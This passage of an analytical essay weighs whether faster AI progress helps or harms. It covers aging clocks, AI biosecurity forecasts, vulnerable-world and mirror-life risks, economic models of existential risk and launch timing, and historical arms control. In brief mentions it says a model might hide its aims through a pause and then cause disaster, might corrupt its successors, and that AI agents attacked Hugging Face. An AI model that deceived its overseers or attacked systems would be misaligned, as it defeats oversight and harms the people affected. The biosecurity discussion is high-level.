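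Some optimists expect "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds more than one year to remaining life expectancy every year. If a 50-year-old can expect to live another 30 years and progress adds 0.2 years annually, close to the recent rate in Olshansky's countries, she will live about 37 more years. If progress adds 0.9 years annually, she will live another 300. At one year or more, her remaining life expectancy never shrinks, though an accident could still kill her. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast implied that Americans would pass this point by about 2011.

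Several companies are trying to treat aging directly. OpenAI worked with one of them, Retro Biosciences, to build a model for designing proteins, but acknowledges that computer tests of such models often reveal little about how useful they are in practice. Human trials are a bigger problem, because proving that a drug lengthens life could take decades. A quicker way to test such a drug is with an "aging clock", a program that estimates a person's biological age from proteins in the blood.

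When Insilico applied six such clocks to blood samples from 42 patients in the rentosertib trial, patients on the drug appeared 2.6 to 6.2 years younger relative to those on the placebo, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging*. The patients were ill, however, so the clocks may have registered an improvement in their lungs. The effect was also strongest around the fourth of the 12 weeks, which is unexpected for a drug that steadily slows aging. Researchers still disagree about whether the clocks predict how long people will live. If they don't, trials of aging drugs will remain slow however quickly AI designs the drugs. Even with rapid AI progress, the LEAP panel's median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years, which seems more plausible than 150.

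### How medical knowledge could help an attacker

Someone who understands why a virus spreads can use that knowledge to design a vaccine, or to make the virus spread more easily. Few people have had both the skill and the wish to cause a pandemic. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons but killed nobody with them.

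Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that skill and restraint have tended to go together. A person who spends years becoming an expert biologist usually has self-discipline and a career to lose. AI could give similar abilities to people who have neither. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic in any year. The yearly risk would be about 1% with 10,000 capable people and 63% with a million.

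Skeptics reply that information is only part of what an attacker needs. Much laboratory skill comes from practice, and a beginner can follow written instructions, fail repeatedly and not know why. This is a strong reason not to treat every good score by an AI on a biology exam as a warning. The objection is weaker if the AI can diagnose failed experiments, and weaker still if laboratories let AI control robots that do the practical work.

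### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons are gray partly because they require rare materials and large facilities. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made them at home with sand and a microwave oven.

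Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless they change how the world is governed. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. The danger comes from a combination of three conditions: states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing an attack, countries can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and some of the world's billions of people would be willing to cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

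Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. People can't uninvent a black ball, but another invention may make it harmless, as a vaccine does with a virus, and the image of the urn makes this easy to miss. The order of discovery therefore matters, and so does the time between an attack becoming possible and a defense becoming available.

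His possible remedies include far more effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone. This would reduce the danger from small groups but make it much easier to establish the kind of permanent tyranny that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. Good vaccines and clean indoor air would reduce the need for surveillance, which is one reason to prefer defenses that don't depend on identifying the attacker.

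### Mirror life

A technology could be a black ball even if nobody meant any harm. Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned of one possible case in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* in December 2024. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

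Scientists were interested in mirror molecules because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so a drug made from them could last longer. Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and which the scientists consider safe. They estimate that a living mirror cell is probably at least a decade away, but faster progress in biology could bring it closer.

The property that would make mirror drugs last could make mirror bacteria very dangerous. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might miss reversed ones. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The scientists therefore feared that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop them.

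Nobody has made a mirror organism, so all this is inferred from how ordinary cells work. Mirror bacteria might grow slowly because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, and some immune defenses might still work. The scientists thought the bacteria would still find enough usable nutrients to survive. Some antibiotics might treat infected people, but nobody could give antibiotics to every wild animal and plant. Several of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror life, but the group recommended that nobody do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

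### How much risk does AI add?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

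Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Later models have gone further. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with OpenAI's safety filters switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any model the testers had previously examined on three of their four tests of biological knowledge.

The experts may have assumed that a model with such a score would also be good at many other things an attacker needs, so the risk may not now be 1.5% a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly argues that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities doesn't show how much more likely an attack has become. It therefore combines test results with historical cases and expert judgment, but it still relies heavily on judgment because there have been so few attacks to learn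 from.

The institute also asked how much safeguards would help if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% without the safeguards, and at 0.4% if governments and companies adopted two kinds. AI companies would keep the most capable models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private and make it harder to trick the models into giving dangerous help. Suppliers of synthetic genetic material would have to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about 90% of the extra risk.

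The experts' figures are for 2028 only. The table shows what each would mean if it stayed the same for longer.

| Situation | Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| AI matches leading virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% | 53% |
| AI enables half of non-experts, no new safeguards | 1.25% | 12% | 47% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% | 4% | 18% |

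The safeguard result is encouraging, but it depends on conditions that aren't currently met. Several companies publish the weights of capable models, and anyone who downloads one can try to remove its protections. Not all countries require suppliers to screen their orders. The 0.4% estimate describes what these policies might achieve if governments adopted them, so it is a poor guide to how safe people are now.

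Whether even the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% a year outweighs the benefits of faster medicine depends almost entirely on how likely the very worst pandemics are, which the institute's question doesn't measure. If an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points of risk would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year, compared with about 2.5 million from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. If it killed 800 million, the same extra risk would mean 9.6 million expected deaths a year.

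### Can defense keep up?

Screening purchases can stop a biological attack before it begins. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, proposes that the United States require checks on orders for synthetic genetic material and license buyers of sensitive laboratory equipment, then extend these rules abroad through treaties. AI could make the checks faster and more accurate, but governments would still have to require them.

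If an attack gets through, early detection limits the damage. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows 16-fold in 20 days, so health officials who find it 20 days sooner face one-sixteenth as many cases. They can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travelers, and AI can help them pick out a real threat from many harmless results.

Vaccines take longer, and most of that time now goes to testing and manufacturing rather than design. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the FDA didn't authorize it until that December, so even a perfect AI designer would have saved almost no time. If a vaccine took only 100 days to test and manufacture, an outbreak that doubled every five days would still grow from one case to about a million in that time if nothing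 else slowed it. Faster trials and spare factories would help, as they would with Amodei's cures.

Cleaner air can slow the spread of any airborne disease, even one nobody has identified. Buildings can have better ventilation, filters or ultraviolet lamps that disable germs, and people can wear good masks. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, an outbreak shrinks once these measures block more than half of transmission. Two measures that each block 30% would be just enough, since each person would then infect an average of 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 others. If each person would otherwise infect six others, the measures would have to block more than five-sixths of transmission.

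For the next several years, faster AI progress probably favors attackers. A new model can spread expertise on the day a company releases it, while defenders have to pass laws, build factories and refit buildings. Attackers also don't need safety trials or regulatory approval. They still have to do difficult laboratory work, and defenders have far more money and scientists, so this advantage doesn't make a successful attack likely in any one year.

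Defenders could gain the advantage once they have widespread detection, cleaner indoor air and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Better AI would then help them find an outbreak and respond to it within days. Mirror life might remain an exception, because vaccines and clean buildings wouldn't protect forests or crops. For most other threats, when defenders gain the advantage depends more on construction and public spending than on AI. Slower AI progress would help only if governments used the extra years to build these defenses.

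## Does faster progress raise or lower the odds of a good outcome?

Faster progress reduces some dangers and increases others. A state risk builds up with each year people spend in a dangerous condition, such as living with large nuclear arsenals. A transition risk comes from a one-time change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. The distinction comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though "transition risk" is Toby Ord's term, as Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

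A state risk, which lasts as long as a dangerous condition does, adds up to 18% over 100 years if it is 0.2% a year. If faster progress ends the condition after 50 years, the total is 9.5%. Faster progress doesn't reduce a transition risk, which comes from taking a particular step, because a step with a fixed 20% chance of disaster is as dangerous in 2030 as in 2080. If people would have used the extra time to prepare, faster progress makes the step more dangerous.

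Building superintelligence would be a one-time transition risk, but if it went well it might end ongoing state risks such as nuclear war. Suppose the state risk is 0.2% a year, the transition risk starts at 20%, and each year of preparation cuts the transition risk by a tenth.

| Years of waiting | State risk while waiting | One-time risk at the end | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
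| 10 | 2% | 7% | 91.2% |
| 22 | 4.3% | 2% | 93.8% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 18.1% | almost 0% | 81.9% |

Waiting about 22 years is best here. Until then, each extra year of preparation removes more risk than the year adds, and after that it removes less than the year adds. If preparation achieved nothing, every year of waiting would increase the total risk. If there were no state risk, waiting would be worthwhile for as long as preparation helped.

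### Will richer societies buy more safety?

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the total risk of an existential catastrophe. They start by assuming that the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, A, and that society passes through each level once. If δ(A) is the yearly risk at level A and dA/dt is the speed of progress, the total risk is

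X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the chance of long-term survival is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time people spend at each level, so it also halves X.

In this model, stopping progress eventually leads to catastrophe because the yearly risk never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Each year might be safer than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

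Faster progress improves the odds of survival only if the yearly risk eventually falls toward zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could, because people would spend more on safety as they got richer. In the next version of their model, new technology increases the danger, but society can give up some consumption to reduce it. The result depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If γ is above 1, the yearly risk rises at first, but people eventually give up so much consumption for safety that it falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting. Economists describe a similar "Kuznets curve" for pollution, which may get worse as a poor country industrializes and improve once the country can afford clean air.

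Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a γ of 1.5 and a risk that is now 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is then about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-time risk of 1.1% from the jump would cancel the gain. The LEAP panel's estimates under rapid and slow AI progress differed by 8 percentage points, although for a lesser catastrophe.

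They also consider dangers that come from developing technology rather than having it. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, and people don't change their safety spending. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the duration of each stage, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If every invention carries a fixed risk whenever it appears, ζ is 1 and speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

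Safety spending can make speed less harmful in this case too, but their model assumes that one safety measure protects against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works this way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of a later version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. This is a good argument against stopping technology forever, but it doesn't show that progress is too slow today, because the safest rate could be above zero and below the current one.

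In a forum discussion of the early draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the yearly risk would drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The risk would not fall that far, because existing nuclear weapons would remain. Another comment there cites Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AGI. If so, extra researchers and computing power would speed up unsafe AGI more than safe AGI.

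That argument is more damaging because the main result requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which they don't. Danger grows with the level of technology, A, while protection improves at its own pace, so the yearly risk after t years is A/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI progress may be closer to this example than to a balanced speed-up, since software can improve much faster than laws.

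The effect of wealth also depends on whether governments choose sensibly between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that present policy is far from the best available. A rich country in an arms race may build a dangerous weapon because its rival might, even if its citizens have little need for more consumption. The paper also doesn't support leaving dangerous technology unregulated, because growth in the model reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

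### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Even if faster progress raises the risk of extinction, people might reasonably accept some risk in exchange for its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk they should accept. In his simple model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing that year of life, which is an expected loss of 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

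How long this takes depends on γ. If γ is 1, consumption must rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption must rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% from the start, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the model is useful mainly for showing how much the results depend on them.

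In Jones's second model, society faces the whole extinction risk once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. The row for a γ of 1.5 applies his formula to the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
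| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is above 1, consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling. Even infinite wealth is then only a little better than fast growth, so it can't justify much risk. Longer life can justify much more, because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. Halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which makes a much larger gamble worthwhile. The case for accepting high risks therefore depends more on whether AI can slow aging than on its effect on the economy.

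In Jones's model, the effect of giving future generations more weight depends on whether AI lengthens life. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk of extinction falls toward zero, because extinction would deprive every later generation of life. But the acceptable risk can exceed 90% if AI also lengthens life, because every later generation would live longer too. The 90% figure is hard to take seriously because it assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% a year forever. If ordinary medicine halved that rate within a century, most future people would get the longer lives anyway.

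Jones acknowledges that his models leave out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. They also treat losing 10% of the population for certain as equal to a 10% chance of losing everyone, although many people would consider the second much worse. Houlden's extension of *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) lets society pause before using AI. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

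### What delay costs people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about how long to wait before building superintelligence. Bostrom considers only the effects on people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

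He begins by comparing building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it would therefore raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

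Most people who want to slow AI down don't want to ban it forever, so his model of timing is more useful. Delay costs lives through ordinary deaths and saves lives if safety research makes the eventual launch less dangerous. Rearranging his formula gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

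| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety research is slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is fast, a long wait is unnecessary because the work is soon done.

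In Bostrom's model, people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, while those who expect life after superintelligence to be much better should wait less. Bostrom also expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

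The short waits depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, and the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The gain the LEAP panel expects from rapid AI progress is closer to 20 years than to 1,400.

The results depend even more on whose lives count. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would weigh delay by the small yearly risk of extinction rather than by the 2.5% of people who die each year in Bostrom's model. If this state risk is 0.2% a year, the same starting risk and rate of safety progress give the 22-year wait from the first table. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore differ by more than 20 years on when to launch it.

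In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who at 58 has more to gain from haste than most young people, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding AI up, a view he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other critics reject Bostrom's way of counting, which includes only the length and quality of each person's life. In LessWrong's discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers point out that people alive today also want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end, and the model leaves out those wishes. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse this way of counting as a complete moral view, but thinks it deserves a place in one. He also argues that governments already care much more about present citizens than about distant generations. That is probably true, but it is a poor reason to adopt the same priorities when the decision could end humanity.

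Another reader in the same discussion objects that some outcomes are worse than death, since a few people who controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formula treats failure as death, so any real chance of something worse would lower the acceptable risk. Others ask why he gives no probability that medicine will slow aging without superintelligence. He agrees that such progress would make a longer delay worthwhile. If age-related decline were about to slow by 90%, he writes, waiting 50 years would be no worse for people than waiting less than ten is now.

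His model also assumes that risk falls steadily with time, but time alone doesn't make AI safer. A pause in training large models might leave safety researchers with nothing new to study while chips and algorithms kept improving. AI could then advance in one dangerous leap when the pause ended. If only careful companies paused, the risk would rise in the meantime. These possibilities are reasons to plan what a pause would achieve before starting one, but weaker reasons to go as fast as possible, because haste also gives researchers less time to study each system.

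A choice that is reasonable for one person may be bad for humanity. Binder's model suggests that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might encourage such people to launch a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. An elderly head of an AI company would have an especially strong personal reason to hurry.

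### Less time to notice mistakes

None of these models includes the way people usually make technology safe, which is to notice a problem, work out its cause and fix it. If this takes a year and AI capability doubles every year, the systems in use when the fix is ready will be twice as capable as the one that failed. If capability doubles every three months, they will be 16 times as capable, and the fix may no longer work.

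*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speed-up to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have as many decisions to make but much less time to understand them. AI advisers could help, though people would still have to decide whether to trust them.

Ord gives several reasons why AI that improves itself could make this problem worse. It would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, including safety research and a company's own deliberation. If each new model were a large jump from the last, people would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability. A single misaligned system could also corrupt the ones it helped to build. He suggests possible restrictions, such as a monthly limit on capability gains or compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain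 levels.

Extra time helps only when developers can detect problems. A model that successfully hides its aims might behave well throughout a five-year pause and cause a disaster afterwards. Slower progress helps most when problems appear first in weaker systems, as cheating and break-ins have. Daniel Kokotajlo's research group now proposes that the United States and China temporarily pause the most advanced AI research while developers build safeguards. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group is "not exactly de-growthers" and wants people to enjoy AI's benefits.

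### Choosing which technologies come first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed trying to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, an approach now usually called differential technology development. Arguments about speed often assume instead that all technologies have to advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster growth, but they accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in overall speed.

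For example, suppose a new weapon will become available in 10 years, a good defense against it will become available in 15, and the risk is 1.5% in each year between the two.

| Change | Weapon available | Defense available | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 7% |
| Both arrive in half the time | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Only the weapon arrives in half the time | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 14% |
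| The defense arrives five years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 | 0% |

Faster progress can halve the risk or double it, depending on which technologies it affects. Delaying a weapon by five years would do as much good as developing the defense against it five years sooner, but speeding up a defense is often easier politically. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that prohibiting technology went against the whole spirit of the industrial age. It adds that if AI could transform society soon, developing technologies in a better order for even a few years could be quite valuable.

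Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this idea into a program called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to build technologies that make defense easier than attack in four areas: physical security, protection from disease, computer security, and ways of judging whether information is true. He prefers defenses that don't require a central authority to decide who is dangerous. Air filters, for example, don't require the surveillance that Bostrom considered.

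Defensive acceleration is less useful against a misaligned superintelligence, which might find weaknesses in defenses that no human attacker could. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin also suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

A more general objection is that many technologies serve both attack and defense. A program that finds flaws in software helps the owner fix them, but it also helps a thief break in. Alignment is meant to make AI safer, but it also makes AI more useful to customers, which gives companies a reason to build more powerful systems.

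The objection is weaker for air filters, protective masks and spare vaccine factories, which are very hard to turn into weapons, so people can speed them up with little risk. A technology that can cause harm is still worth speeding up if it helps defenders more than attackers, which may depend on how people use it. For example, a program that finds software flaws favors defenders if the software's owners run it and install the repairs before anyone else gets a copy.

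General-purpose AI is the hardest case, because the same model can design a drug, a toxin or its own successor. Developers can't speed up only the good uses by choosing what to invent, but they can give a new model to hospitals and security teams some months before releasing it to everyone. The developer then has to decide who counts as a defender, which gives it the kind of central authority that Buterin wants to avoid.

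## Have societies held back or redirected a technology before?

Delaying a weapon until a defense against it is ready works only if societies can hold a technology back. Technological determinists doubt that they can, because they think technology develops by its own logic and someone will eventually build anything that can be built.

Technological determinists usually claim both that technology shapes society and that it changes independently of society. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, accept the first claim as partly true but reject the second. The best evidence for the second claim is that people have often made the same invention without knowing of one another. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued in 1922 that once people had boats and steam engines, the steamboat was inevitable.

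MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that inventions that look the same often differ in important ways, and that engineers can develop the same device in more than one direction. In their view, known as the social shaping of technology, governments, companies and users help choose among these directions. They add that believing in determinism encourages people to adapt to technology instead of shaping it. The belief can therefore affect what people do even if it is false, as in Fisher and Severini's example of competitors who race to build AGI because they think it is inevitable.

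Competition between societies explains much of what determinists get right. Japan's Tokugawa rulers kept firearms under tight control for about 250 years, while the country had little contact with foreign armies. This control became much harder to sustain after American warships arrived in 1853. A society is freer to refuse a technology when no rival will use it against them.

### Does everything possible get built eventually?

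In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a careful version of the determinist idea, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Even if nobody works on a capability directly, general progress will eventually make it so easy to reach that a tiny effort is enough.

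Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. He also notes that people may have a capability without using it.

Bostrom's conjecture sets no dates. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculating machines in the 1820s, but engineers didn't complete most of one until 1991. *Differential Technology Development* notes that the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts. A delay that long would cover the whole next century, so the conjecture could be true even if nearly everyone alive today died without seeing a particular dangerous technology. But if the conjecture is true, restraint can only delay the technology, and people still have to use that time to prepare.

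### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the main practical difficulty in controlling a technology in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once they know enough, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1908, for example, governments could easily have changed the design of cars, but nobody could foresee the smog they would cause. By the time scientists traced Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, the city depended on cars.

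Unpredictable growth makes the dilemma worse. Suppose a technology has a million users, researchers need five years to show that it is harmful, and it becomes very hard to change once it has 64 million users.

| Number of users doubles every | Time until 64 million users | Time left to act after the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 1 year |
| 6 months | 3 years | None, the evidence comes 2 years late |

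A government that doesn't know which row it is in can't tell whether it is safe to wait for evidence.

Acting early also has a downside. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models how people learn about a technology both by using it, which is risky because they can't undo it, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later. Still, the paper judges the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. That judgment may need revising, since the paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

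Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology under control, and Genus and Stirling list some of them in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, such as keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that still work when people make mistakes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. Regulators don't need to fully understand a new industrial process if they already know what its waste does to a river. By that reasoning, AI that breaks into computers should be easier to regulate than AI that changes what people believe.

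### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today.

The first attempt to put atomic energy under an international authority failed. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have let the country keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the lesson that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

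The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the others that joined promised not to build any. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities but can't punish anyone, so it reports violations to the UN Security Council. Inspectors can also miss violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the agency found Iran had broken its obligations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret program in 2002. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, but the United States abandoned that deal three years later, while inspectors were still confirming that Iran complied. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006.

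Most governments that considered building nuclear weapons decided against it. Countries started or considered about 31 to 38 weapons programs, depending on the estimate, and South Africa dismantled six finished weapons. Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than law to limit the spread. Rare materials and the need for large factories also helped, even though the basic scientific secrets got out. American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a substitute for weapons of their own.

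Kennedy's figure doesn't prove that the treaty worked. He was describing what might happen if efforts at control failed, so either the efforts succeeded or his fear was exaggerated. Governments also restrained only the spread of the bomb. None of the five countries the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons has given them up.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Members report on themselves and consult one another if they suspect a violation.

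The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the program only when scientists began to defect in 1989. Inspections might not have exposed the program, because much of the equipment used to make biological weapons can also be used to make vaccines. Countries have also resisted inspection for commercial reasons. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected one proposed method partly because it might reveal company secrets.

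Sandberg still thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has slowed their spread. That is plausible, but countries also had practical reasons to avoid them, since germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States had already given up its offensive program in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has mostly held back countries that had little use for the weapons, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them.

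### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were widely used before anyone knew they were dangerous. Companies put them in refrigerators and later in spray cans because they aren't flammable or poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. By then a large industry depended on CFCs, so they had reached the late stage at which Collingridge said a technology becomes expensive to change.

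The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to cutting production of CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Every UN member has joined, and countries have ended about 99% of their use of these chemicals. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which made the harm easy to show. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could earn money by selling replacements. A fund paid poorer countries to switch.

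Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reports how much it makes and trades of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and scientists check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years because of production missing from the national reports. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty also fell short in another way. Many of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those too.

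### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

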